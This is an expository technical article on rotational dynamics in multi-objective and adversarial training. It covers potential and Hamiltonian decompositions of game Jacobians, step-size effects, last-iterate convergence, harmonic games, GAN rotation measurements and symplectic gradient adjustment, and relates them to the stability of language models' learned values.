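# Rotational dynamics in multi-objective training and the stability of learned values

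## Why training with several objectives may never settle

Rotational dynamics are circling or spiralling movements of a machine-learning model's parameters during training. They can arise when several learners or objectives shape the parameters at once. The subject grew out of game theory and work on generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks that learn by competing with each other. It is now relevant to language models, because several of the methods developers use to shape their behaviour set one model against another or balance several goals. If the parameters circle during such training, the finished model's behaviour depends partly on when the developer stops training.

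### Descent on a single loss

A neural network's parameters are numbers, often billions of them, and a loss is a function that scores every setting of those numbers, with lower scores being better. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, and repeats. Each step replaces w with w − η∇ℓ(w), where w is the parameters, ℓ is the loss, and η is the step size, or learning rate.

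With a single loss, training settles because gradient descent keeps reducing that loss. If the steps are infinitely small, the loss changes at the rate −‖∇ℓ‖², which is never positive. The parameters cannot return to a point they have left, because the loss would have to rise. If the loss has a lower bound and the parameters stay within bounds, the gradient approaches zero and the movement dies out, usually at a local minimum. Real training takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from samples, so the parameters jitter, but the loss is still a single measure of progress.

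Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat models on human judgements, keeps to this pattern in its textbook form. The model in training is called the policy, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A reward model is another network, trained on human or AI judgements of which responses are better, that scores the policy's responses. Training then maximises

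average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref a fixed reference model, most often the model as it stood before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The second term is the KL penalty, and the number β sets its strength. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for it: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Not every developer uses it. Some recent training recipes leave it out, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

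While the reward model and the reference model stay frozen, the whole objective is a single function of one set of parameters. Lambert derives its optimum in closed form. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Nothing in such an objective makes training circle. Training can circle once something else in the loop also learns, such as an opponent, a reward model that developers keep retraining, or a penalty weight that rises and falls with the policy's behaviour.

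### When each learner has its own loss

A game between learners is a training setup with two or more players, in which each player updates only its own parameters by following the gradient of its own loss. That loss may depend on every player's parameters. The natural place for training to settle is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

The smallest example that shows the difficulty has two players. Player 1 controls a number x and has the loss xy, and player 2 controls a number y and has the loss −xy. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change its loss by changing its own number.

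If the players start at x = 1, y = 0, player 2's gradient, −x, is negative, so descent increases y. Once y is positive, player 1's gradient, which is y, makes descent decrease x. When x becomes negative, player 2's gradient changes sign and y starts to fall. Each player always moves in the direction that lowers its own loss, but the other player's movement keeps undoing the gain. In continuous time the solution is x = cos t, y = sin t, a circle of radius 1 around the equilibrium, completed every 2π units of time.

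Player 1's loss along this path is ½ sin 2t. It swings between −½ and ½ twice a lap, so a developer watching the loss curve would see it improve steadily, then worsen steadily, with no overall trend. Without a single objective, there is no way to measure progress, which *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) lists as one of three basic problems with gradient methods in games. The other two are the cycles themselves and the very small learning rates that rotation can force on training even where it converges.

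### Splitting the forces of training

The update field gives the direction in which training moves the parameters at each point in parameter space. That direction is −ξ, where ξ is the vector formed by stacking each player's gradient with respect to its own parameters. In the example, ξ = (y, −x).

The Jacobian of the game, J, is the matrix that shows how ξ changes when each parameter changes a little. (By convention, the minus sign is kept outside ξ so that positive numbers mean stability.) Some entries describe how a player's gradient responds to its own parameters, and the others how it responds to the other players'. With only one loss, J is the ordinary matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. In a game, the rows come from different losses, so J need not be symmetric.

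Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, proposed to read the behaviour of a game off the two halves of this matrix, and Letcher and colleagues worked the idea out further. Every square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix:

J = S + A, with S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2,

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. S is the potential part and A the rotational part. In the example J has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so S is zero and A is all there is.

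A short calculation explains the names of the two halves. Let u be the displacement from an equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, ξ is approximately Ju, so the squared distance changes at the rate −2uᵀJu. Since uᵀAu is zero for any antisymmetric matrix A, this rate equals −2uᵀSu. Whether an infinitely small step leads closer or further away therefore depends only on the potential part, S. The rotational part, A, only adds movement at right angles to u.

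When A is zero everywhere, the setup is a potential game, which means ξ is the gradient of a single function φ and the players' separate descents add up to descent on φ. Everything said above about one loss then applies, including its conditions. The players can't circle, but they aren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. For example, if both players have the loss xy, the Jacobian becomes symmetric, φ is xy, and the origin is still a Nash equilibrium. But the origin is a saddle point of φ, so after a slight push the players move away from it together, lowering their shared loss without limit.

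When S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the formalism physicists use for systems that conserve energy. The conserved quantity here is H = ½‖ξ‖², half the squared length of the stacked gradient. The gradient of H is Jᵀξ, which equals Aᵀξ in such a game. Its dot product with the direction of movement is, up to sign, ξᵀAᵀξ, which is zero because A is antisymmetric. Training therefore moves along a level set of H. In the example, H is ½(x² + y²), so the radius of the circle stays constant. Descending H would instead lead to the equilibrium, and the same researchers used this fact to build a corrective algorithm called symplectic gradient adjustment.

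Conflict between players does not by itself imply rotation. Letcher and colleagues describe a game in which one player has the loss x² + y² and the other has exactly the opposite loss. The game is zero-sum, but neither player's gradient depends on the other's parameter, so it is a potential game with φ = x² − y². They also give a Hamiltonian game whose losses do not sum to zero. Knowing that a training method is adversarial is therefore not enough to predict how its parameters will move. That depends on the Jacobian, which in most games has both a potential and a Hamiltonian part.

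### Step size and the order of updates

Computers take steps of finite length, which can turn the pure rotation into an outward spiral. Suppose both players compute their gradients at the same moment and then both move. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that each such step in the xy game multiplies the squared distance from the centre by 1 + η². With a step size of η = 0.1, the distance itself grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, and by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps, which is a little over a lap and a half.

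*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the growth geometrically. The continuous path follows a circle, but a finite step follows the tangent to that circle and so always ends outside it. Smaller steps slow the drift without stopping it. With η = 0.01, the same arc takes 1,000 steps, and the distance from the centre still grows by about 5 per cent.

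Whether the players diverge also depends on the order in which they update. In alternating updates, player 1 moves first and player 2 responds to the new x. This is common practice with neural networks because it avoids storing the old parameters. Bailey and colleagues prove that alternating play has its own conserved quantity, which in this example is x² + y² − ηxy. For any step size η below 2, this keeps the players on an ellipse, so they no longer diverge, but they do not converge either. With η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, and a run that starts at distance 1 from the origin stays between about 0.976 and 1.026 forever.

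The next example adds some potential part to the game. Player 1's loss is now xy + 0.05x² and player 2's is −xy + 0.05y², so each player has a small penalty for moving away from zero. The Jacobian J now has 0.1 on its diagonal, so S is 0.1 times the identity matrix, A is unchanged, and the eigenvalues of J are 0.1 ± i. An eigenvalue's real part gives the rate at which the path approaches the equilibrium, and its imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. In continuous time, the path is now an inward spiral instead of a circle.

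With simultaneous steps the spiral closes only if the steps are short enough. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derive the limit for an eigenvalue with real part a and imaginary part b. Up to their sign convention, the step size must stay below

(1/a) · 2/(1 + (b/a)²).

For a = 0.1 and b = 1 this gives 20/101, or about 0.198. Without the xy terms the limit would have been 20, and a single step of size 10 would have landed exactly on the minimum. Rotation therefore cuts the largest stable step size by a factor of 101. The best step size for simultaneous updates, close to 0.1, shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by only about half a per cent per step. Above 0.198 the players spiral outward from an equilibrium that is stable in continuous time. Alternating updates converge here for any step size below about 1.8.

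The table gives the distance from the centre after 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from x = 1, y = 0. The continuous path runs for the same total time, 10 units.

| Losses | Continuous path | Simultaneous steps | Alternating steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy and −xy | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.02 |
| xy + 0.05x² and −xy + 0.05y² | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The added terms work roughly like a KL penalty on a policy that faces a learning opponent. Both pull the player towards a fixed point, which enlarges the potential part of the game. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that such a term makes the players converge quickly, but to the equilibrium of the modified game. In the example, the fixed point happens to be the true equilibrium, so the added terms don't move it. If player 1's anchor is moved to x = 1, with the term 0.05(x − 1)², the players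 settle near x = 0.01, y = 0.10 instead of at the origin. A stronger pull makes training settle faster but, in general, further from the equilibrium of the original game.

### The last iterate and the average iterate

Whether training converges depends on whether one measures the last iterate, which is the set of parameters at the end of training, or the average iterate, which is the mean of the strategies used throughout. On the circle, the average position after each full lap is exactly the centre, while the current position is as far from it as at the start. Gidel and colleagues prove that with alternating steps in the xy game, the average's distance from the equilibrium after t steps is proportional to 1/(ηt), although the players' current strategies never approach the equilibrium. With simultaneous steps, the average diverges too.

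Much of the classical theory of learning in games concerns averages. Its central concept is regret, the amount by which a player's total payoff falls short of what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. A learning rule is "no-regret" if this shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. But Cai and colleagues stress that the strategies actually played can cycle or even behave chaotically.

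Newer guarantees are often also limited to averages. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) studied games in which strategies are probabilities over actions, and assumed an equilibrium that gives every action some weight. They proved that under alternating updates, the error of the averaged strategies shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, where the known guarantee for simultaneous updates is 1/√T. Making the error 100 times smaller then takes about 100 times as many rounds instead of 10,000 times as many.

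A developer, however, deploys the last iterate. Using the average policy would mean keeping saved versions from throughout training and drawing one at random for each response. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, consider the storage and computation this would take enormous, and they treat last-iterate convergence as a requirement for any method meant for language models. Of the six algorithms they compare for one language-model task, three have guarantees only for the average policy. Averaging the weights of the saved versions would take much less storage and computation, but a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights, so the averaged network need not behave like the average policy.

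The problem can be avoided in simpler settings. Cai and colleagues give a general method for turning one learning rule into another whose last iterates are the average iterates of the first. The method requires each player's payoff to be linear in its own strategy and in the joint strategy of its opponents. Games over probabilities can meet this condition, but losses written in terms of a neural network's weights generally do not.

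In the example, suppose for illustration that x measured how readily a model refuses doubtful requests, and that training used alternating steps of 0.1 from x = 1. Stopping after 16 steps would produce a model with x close to 0, and stopping after 31 would produce one with x close to −1. Training would not have been heading towards either point, and a developer could not tell this from the loss at the moment of stopping. The value of x can also change after a run ends, because leading models by 2026 go through many successive rounds of training, as Lambert describes, and each round may begin where the previous one stopped.

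A refusal habit of this sort is a disposition, a lasting tendency of a trained model to behave in a certain way across situations. Dispositions that concern what the model favours can be called its learned values. Whether training makes them stable depends partly on the dynamics just described. The same two questions therefore apply to debate, attacker-defender training, combined reward models, safety constraints and learning from cyclic preferences. Is the rotational part strong enough, relative to the potential part and at the step sizes developers use in practice, to keep the last iterate moving? And has anyone observed the model's behaviour moving with it?

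## What the two-part decomposition predicts and where it fails

A resting point is a setting of the parameters where ξ is zero, so training stops. The potential part S determines whether an infinitely small step moves towards or away from such a point. But a path can move away at first and still arrive, so S alone is not always enough to predict where training ends up, and the eigenvalues of the whole Jacobian are needed.

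### The eigenvalue test

Near a resting point, the displacement u changes at the rate −Ju. The solution combines terms that shrink or grow like e^(−λt), one for each eigenvalue λ of J. The point therefore attracts nearby paths when every eigenvalue has a positive real part. If any real part is negative, almost all nearby paths leave. If the smallest real part is exactly zero, as in the xy game, the linear approximation cannot determine whether the point attracts nearby paths.

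J passes this test if S is positive definite, meaning that uᵀSu is positive for every nonzero u. Let v be an eigenvector of J with length 1, possibly with complex entries, and let v* be its conjugate transpose. The real part of its eigenvalue is v*Sv, which is positive, and A contributes only to the imaginary part. So even a large rotational part does not prove that there is cycling.

Rotation restricts the step size. When Letcher and colleagues ran simultaneous gradient descent on the damped xy game, with losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy, the players converged very slowly with a step size of 0.01 and diverged at 0.032.

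The path may not spiral even when A is nonzero. If each player controls one number and J has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), the path spirals only if J's eigenvalues are complex, which requires (a − d)² + 4bc to be negative. This happens when b and c have opposite signs and 4|bc| is greater than (a − d)².

### Settling at a point that is not an equilibrium

A positive definite S is sufficient for attraction but not necessary. Let player 1 have the loss −x²/2 + 2xy and player 2 the loss y² − 2xy. Then ξ = (−x + 2y, 2y − 2x), and J has the rows (−1, 2) and (−2, 2). Its eigenvalues are about 0.5 ± 1.32i, so the origin attracts. Yet S is diagonal with entries −1 and 2, so it isn't positive definite.

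The entry −1 belongs to player 1. If y stays at 0, player 1's loss is −x²/2, which is highest at x = 0, so player 1 could lower its loss by moving in either direction. The origin is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although training converges to it. Letcher (2020) uses a scaled copy of this Jacobian in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* to prove that stable dynamics and favourable curvature for each player are separate properties.

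Player 2's reaction keeps player 1 there. From x = 1, y = 0, player 1 moves further out, but player 2 raises y twice as fast. Once y exceeds x/2, player 1's gradient changes sign and x starts to fall. In continuous time, the distance from the origin first grows by about 37 per cent, then falls to about 1 per cent of its starting value after 10 units of time.

The outcome also depends on how fast player 2 learns. If player 2 learns r times as fast as player 1, the eigenvalues sum to 2r − 1 and their product is 2r, so both real parts are positive only when r is above ½. When r is below ½, the players spiral outward. If player 2 stops learning at y = 0, x grows in proportion to eᵗ. A model that had settled at such a point would therefore drift away if its developer froze the opponent and kept training the model.

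A positive definite S rules this out. If we weight each player's squared distance from the resting point by the inverse of its learning rate, the weighted total falls at the rate 2uᵀSu, so the point attracts at any ratio of learning rates. The point is also at least a local equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that if S has no negative eigenvalues anywhere near a resting point, no player can gain by a small change to its own parameters. This is because each player's own second derivatives form a diagonal block of S, which then cannot have negative eigenvalues either.

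### Dependence on coordinates and learning rates

The split into S and A depends on the parameters' units. For the losses x² + 2xy and y² + xy/2, the Jacobian has rows (2, 2) and (½, 2), so A has off-diagonal entries 0.75 and −0.75. But the Jacobian's eigenvalues, 3 and 1, are both real, so no spiral occurs.

If player 2 learns four times as fast, its row of the Jacobian becomes (2, 8). The matrix is then symmetric, so it has no rotational part, and the two players together descend the single function x² + 2xy + 4y².

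The faster learning is unnecessary. If we keep the original learning rates and record player 2's parameter as w = 2y, the same training run is descent on x² + xw + w². Its Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so its eigenvalues are again 3 and 1. Changing the units changed S and A but not the eigenvalues, because the eigenvalues describe the movement itself.

Letcher and colleagues show that orthogonal changes of coordinates, such as rotating the axes, do preserve the split. They give a similar example with the losses xy and 2xy, and point out that such cases often arise with neural networks, because adaptive training methods rescale each parameter's learning rate by a positive number. Monderer and Shapley's (1996) original definition of a potential game already allows for this, since each player may have a separate positive weight.

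No such weights can remove the rotation in the game with losses xy and −xy, because multiplying by positive numbers never changes the sign of a matrix entry. For a trained network, the size of A relative to S is not informative by itself, because it depends on the scale of the weights and on the optimiser. The analysis should therefore use the matrix that governs the updates actually applied.

### From single points to whole games

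J varies across parameter space, and the split applies to it separately at each point. But a game cannot in general be written as the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game (one in which S is zero everywhere), as Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*.

The obstacle is that Hamiltonian games are a very narrow class, because every second derivative of ξ must be zero. Let ξᵢⱼₖ be the derivative of the i-th component of ξ with respect to the j-th and k-th parameters. In a Hamiltonian game, J is antisymmetric everywhere, so exchanging i and j reverses the sign of ξᵢⱼₖ. Exchanging j and k changes nothing, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Alternating the two exchanges, three times each, returns the indices to their original order but reverses the sign, so ξᵢⱼₖ equals its own negative and must be zero.

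In a Hamiltonian game, ξ is therefore a linear function plus a constant, and A is the same matrix everywhere. Adding a potential game changes only S. So a game can be the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game only if its rotational part, A, is the same at every point, which is unlikely for neural networks.

The losses xy³ and −x³y fail this condition, since the off-diagonal entries of A are ±1.5(x² + y²). The players still move in closed loops, because x⁴ + y⁴ stays constant along their path. S is not zero in this game, so cycling does not require a game to be Hamiltonian either.

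Zhou and colleagues offer two other decompositions, built around fields with zero divergence. The divergence is the sum of the diagonal entries of J, and when it is zero, a small cloud of starting points keeps its volume as training moves it. The cloud may circulate, but it may also drift off to infinity. Their first decomposition also requires the losses and their first two derivatives to have finite squared integrals over the whole parameter space, which even xy does not satisfy.

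### Potential and harmonic parts of finite games

The decomposition is cleaner for finite games, in which each player chooses from a fixed list of actions. Candogan and colleagues found this version in 2011, and *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) connected it to learning. The construction starts from a graph with one node for every combination of actions. An edge joins two combinations that differ in only one player's action, and the number on the edge is what that player gains by switching.

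In a potential game, a player's gain from switching actions equals the resulting change in a potential function φ. Players who keep switching to better actions raise φ until no single switch helps. In a harmonic game, the gains from all possible switches at each combination of actions add up to zero, so if one switch would bring a gain, some other switch would bring a loss. Every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. The two parts are unique up to changes in payoff that don't affect how each player's own actions compare.

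Matching Pennies is the standard example of a harmonic game. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 takes 1 point from player 2 if the coins match, and player 2 takes 1 point from player 1 if they differ. At every combination, the loser would gain 2 points by switching alone, and the winner would lose 2.

Suppose the stakes are uneven, so that player 1 gets 3 for a match and −3 otherwise, while player 2 gets −1 for a match and 1 otherwise. The potential part gives both players 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The harmonic part is Matching Pennies with doubled payoffs, so player 1 gets 2 for a match and −2 otherwise, and player 2 gets the opposite. The two parts sum to the original payoffs.

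This split also depends on a choice of scale. A follow-up paper, *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024), uses a broader definition of harmonic games that lets each action carry a positive weight. If player 2's gains count three times as much as player 1's, the game with uneven stakes is harmonic and has no potential part.

Harmonic games are a better model of pure conflict than zero-sum games, because some zero-sum games are also potential games. A two-player zero-sum game is harmonic when it has an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. Legacci and colleagues stress that harmonic games also cover conflicts among three or more players. With that many players, the zero-sum condition means little, because adding a dummy player whose payoff offsets the others' total makes any game zero-sum.

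### Poincaré recurrence

A system is Poincaré recurrent if almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The classical argument assumes that the motion preserves volume and stays within a region of finite volume. As a small ball of starting points moves through time, its successive images all have the same volume, so they cannot all fit into the region without two of them overlapping. Running time backwards from that overlap shows that some later image overlaps the original ball.

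The standard case in learning is exponential weights, where each player chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's total payoff so far. These probabilities change very slowly near 0, so ordinary Euclidean volume is the wrong measure. Legacci and colleagues replaced it with one that suits the rule and proved that the continuous-time dynamics preserve this volume if and only if the game is harmonic. In harmonic games, the dynamics also conserve a quantity that keeps each path away from the edges, where some action has probability 0. In Matching Pennies, this quantity is p(1 − p)q(1 − q), where p and q are the players' probabilities of showing heads.

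The follow-up extends the recurrence result to every harmonic game, with any number of players, and to a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Under these rules, each player adopts the strategy that maximises total payoff so far minus a penalty that favours mixing. An entropy-based penalty gives exponential weights.

Under all these rules, each player's regret never exceeds a fixed bound, which is the best possible guarantee. Yet the strategies keep returning to where they started, and Legacci and colleagues remark that "it is debatable if the players have learned anything at all." The theorem doesn't limit how long a return takes, so a training run of ordinary length might appear to drift steadily.

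Finite steps change the result, much as they do in the xy game. With a Euclidean penalty and step size η, each simultaneous step in Matching Pennies multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16η². The players reach the edge of the strategy space and then cycle through best responses.

An extrapolation step reverses this. Each player makes a tentative move, then uses the payoffs there to update from its original position. Legacci and colleagues proved that with small enough learning rates this leads to a Nash equilibrium in every harmonic game, from any starting point their method allows. Whether players cycle therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

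### How noise changes the picture

Real training estimates its gradients from samples, which adds noise. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) added continuous random shocks to the payoffs in follow-the-regularised-leader and found that the noise pushes play away from the centre of a cycle. In any game and at any noise level, each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy, one that always picks the same action, within a finite time. Play can converge only to pure Nash equilibria, so in a game without any, such as Matching Pennies, it never converges.

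In harmonic games, the quantity that stays constant without noise grows without limit on average with noise, so play drifts towards the edge of the strategy space. The average time to leave any region in the interior is finite, but the average time to return to it is infinite. Near the edge, the players keep alternating at random between nearly pure strategies, without settling permanently on any group of them.

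The cause is a bias that arises when noisy payoffs are converted into probabilities. In the noisy equations, the conserved quantity gains an extra term that is positive everywhere in the interior, so fluctuations don't cancel out even though the shocks average to zero.

If this carried over to a language model playing against a learning opponent, we would expect its policy to jump between extremes rather than orbit smoothly around a compromise. It may not carry over, because the shocks in the theoretical model never fade and act in every direction. The theoretical model's mixing penalty also stays fixed while total payoffs accumulate, so its effect weakens over time. A KL penalty applied afresh at every update would keep pulling the policy back towards its reference model.

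### Why no algorithm can guarantee convergence

Extrapolation works in harmonic games, but Letcher proved that no algorithm meeting two modest requirements can make every game converge. The result covers any algorithm that computes the next parameters from the previous ones, including randomised rules and rules that use second derivatives or predictions of an opponent's moves.

An algorithm is "reasonable" if it meets two requirements. First, it may stop only where ξ is zero, since anywhere else some player could still improve. Second, with suitable settings, it must almost never converge to a strict maximum, which is a point where ξ is zero and −S is positive definite, so each player's own loss is at a local peak.

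An algorithm is "global" if its parameters stay bounded and converge from any starting point, again with suitable settings. Letcher requires this only in well-behaved games, where all losses are smooth and rise without limit far from the origin, and J is invertible at every resting point. Gradient descent on a single loss meets these requirements.

Letcher then constructed a well-behaved game with two players, each controlling one number, whose only resting point is a strict maximum. Any algorithm on this game must diverge to infinite losses, converge to the maximum, stop somewhere that is not a resting point, or keep moving forever within bounds. No reasonable algorithm therefore converges globally on it. This cannot happen with a single loss, because a smooth loss that rises in every direction always has a lowest point.

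A simpler zero-sum game from the same paper shows the mechanism. Player 1's loss is

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4,

and player 2's is the negative of this. In continuous time, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴), since the xy terms cancel. The rate is positive everywhere inside the circle of radius 1, except at the origin, and negative everywhere outside the circle of radius √2. Almost every path therefore ends up in the ring between the two circles, and there is no resting point in the ring where it could stop.

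This cycle withstands damping better than the circles of the xy game, where even slight damping makes the players converge. Adding the penalties cx²/2 and cy²/2 changes the rate to 2((1 − c)(x² + y²) − x⁴ − y⁴). The origin still repels the players while c is below 1, so a weak penalty shrinks the cycle without ending it. Letcher proved that many existing methods, including alternating updates, extrapolation and symplectic gradient adjustment, almost surely fail to converge in the undamped game at small learning rates. This does not contradict the result on harmonic games, because payoffs in those games are linear in each player's own strategy.

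A game can also have a good resting point that training almost never reaches. For any reasonable algorithm and any failure probability below 1, Letcher constructs a game whose only resting point has a positive definite S but attracts only paths that start in a tiny region around it. The point passes the eigenvalue test, but the test applies only to some neighbourhood of the point and doesn't determine its size.

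A corollary is that, in the games with only a strict maximum, no continuous quantity with a lower bound can decrease at every step of a reasonable algorithm whose parameters stay bounded. Training in these games is therefore difficult to track because no such measure of progress exists.

How much this matters for large models is unknown. The theorems show that bad games exist, and the examples have only two parameters. Letcher leaves open whether such behaviour arises in high-dimensional games of practical interest, such as generative adversarial networks, where good resting points may attract paths from large regions. Differentiable games in general are also too broad a class to predict from, since any smooth dynamical system can arise as gradient descent in some game. A prediction about a particular alignment method has to be based on that method's own losses.

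### Learning without a gradient

Training that follows no single gradient can still find good solutions. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) studied this in *Curl Descent*, using networks with a single loss. They were interested in the brain, where similar signals can strengthen one connection and weaken another. Their rule computes the ordinary gradient but reverses the sign of the update for some of the weights. In effect, training becomes a two-player game in which the reversed weights try to increase the loss that the others try to reduce.

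The smallest case has two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose product should equal a target s. Reversing the update rule for w₂ conserves w₁² + w₂², so the weights can move only along a circle. If that circle meets the solution curve w₁w₂ = s, training can converge, but only to solutions where w₂ is larger than w₁ in absolute value. The other solutions repel nearby weights. If the weights start close to zero, their circle doesn't meet the curve, and they move around it forever.

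In larger networks, the effect depends on which layer the reversed weights are in. Ninou and colleagues analysed two-layer linear networks that learn to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. When they reversed updates in the first layer, the solutions became unstable once the number of inputs exceeded about 0.3 times the number of hidden neurons. The weights then moved chaotically and performance collapsed. Solutions could remain stable with up to half of the second-layer weights reversed, again depending on the network's shape.

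Even past that limit, second-layer reversals often left the test error low. When the researchers started a network only 10⁻¹⁵ away from a solution that had become unstable, the error spiked and then fell again as the weights settled at a different solution. The researchers could not have detected the instability from the original solution's low error.

In a nonlinear network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, adding rotation by reversing the update of one of the 1,010 weights even made training converge faster than gradient descent. The advantage shrank with more reversed weights, but it persisted with up to half of the second layer reversed. Ninou and colleagues suggest that a temporary rise in the loss lets the weights escape saddle points, where gradient descent slows down. All these networks had two layers and a single output, and the researchers leave deeper networks and realistic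 tasks to future work.

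## Generative adversarial networks, the first large test

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, gave researchers their first chance to test these predictions on large neural networks. Most of this work dates from about 2014 to 2021. Image generation has since moved largely to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and train without an opposing network.

A GAN has two players. The generator G turns random numbers z into samples, such as images, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is real. The discriminator is trained to maximise the average of log D(x) over real samples x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones. In the original zero-sum version, the generator minimises the same total. In the common "non-saturating" version, it minimises −log D(G(z)) instead. At the intended equilibrium, generated samples follow the same distribution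 as real ones, so the discriminator can't distinguish them better than chance.

A miniature GAN shows why theorists expected rotation to be the main difficulty. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) introduced the Dirac-GAN, in which every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator gives any number x the score φx. Near θ = φ = 0, the two losses are θφ/2 and −θφ/2 plus constants, which is the xy game at half speed. When the generator reaches the correct output, 0, the discriminator's score still has a slope, which pushes the generator past the target.

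### Measuring rotation in trained networks

The Dirac-GAN has only two parameters, and it was unclear whether real GANs rotate until Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) measured their rotation in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They drew a straight line through parameter space from a run's random starting point to its best-performing parameters, and a little beyond. At points along the line, they computed the cosine of the angle between the line and the update field. They called this cosine the path-angle.

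If the end point only attracts, the update field points forwards before it and backwards after it, so the cosine switches from 1 to −1. If there is only rotation, the field is at right angles to the line almost everywhere, and the cosine is close to 0. A real run never ends exactly on the resting point, so the line passes slightly to one side of it. Where the line passes closest to that point, the circular motion runs parallel to it, and the plot has a narrow bump that reaches 1 or −1. When attraction and rotation are both present, the plot has both the sign switch and a bump, and a higher bump means relatively more rotation. The method needs only gradients, so it takes much less computation than finding eigenvalues.

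Berard and colleagues tested non-saturating GANs and WGAN-GP, a variant that penalises the discriminator when the gradient of its output with respect to its input has a length other than 1. The datasets were 10,000 numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, the MNIST handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 colour photographs. The networks ranged from one with a single hidden layer of 100 units to a ResNet, a deep image network.

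Every plot showed a bump, which indicates rotation. On both image datasets, the bump appeared together with a sign switch, so training was attracted to the end points as well as rotating around them. Many of the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian had large imaginary parts, which confirmed the rotation. For the non-saturating GANs, these eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, where damping is weak, while for WGAN-GP they spread towards positive real parts. Most end points passed the eigenvalue test for attraction. A few failed because they had eigenvalues with negative real parts, but those networks performed about as well as the others.

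The end points were not even local Nash equilibria. In every case, the Hessian of the generator's loss with respect to its own parameters had a clearly negative eigenvalue, so the generator was at a saddle point and could have improved with the discriminator held fixed. For the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10, the same was true of the discriminator. Working image generators can therefore also converge to points that are not equilibria, and Berard and colleagues question whether a good generator needs an equilibrium.

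These measurements describe the update field near the end of training. They do not show that the parameters circled, and an end point that attracts strongly enough would prevent this. The eigenvalues come from the raw gradients, but the image networks were trained with ExtraAdam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient, so the eigenvalues are only a rough guide to the updates the networks received.

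### Symplectic gradient adjustment

If rotation is the problem, the obvious remedy is to bend each update towards the centre. Symplectic gradient adjustment does this in three steps:

1. Compute ξ, the stacked gradients of all players.
2. Compute Aᵀξ, where A is the rotational part of the Jacobian. This equals ½(Jᵀξ − Jξ), and software can compute both products without ever storing J, at the cost of about two extra gradient computations.
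3. Choose λ as 1 or −1, and give the optimiser ξ + λAᵀξ in place of ξ.

In the xy game, Aᵀξ is (x, y), which points directly away from the equilibrium. Descent moves against it, so with λ = 1 the players spiral inwards. At a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous step shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by about 9 per cent instead of increasing it. In a potential game, A is zero, so the adjustment changes nothing.

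The sign matters because a positive λ can also pull the players into a point they should leave. Letcher and colleagues give the losses −εx²/2 − xy and −εy²/2 + xy, where ε is a small positive number. At the origin, each player's loss is at a peak, yet training converges there whenever λ is greater than ε. Their rule takes the sign of

⟨ξ, ∇H⟩ · ⟨Aᵀξ, ∇H⟩ / d + 0.1,

where H is ½‖ξ‖², d is the number of parameters and the angle brackets are dot products. The first product equals ξᵀSξ, so it is positive near points that attract and negative near points that repel. The second indicates whether the adjustment leads towards the nearby point or away from it. Together they bend the update towards attracting points and away from repelling ones, and the added 0.1 favours a positive sign in doubtful cases.

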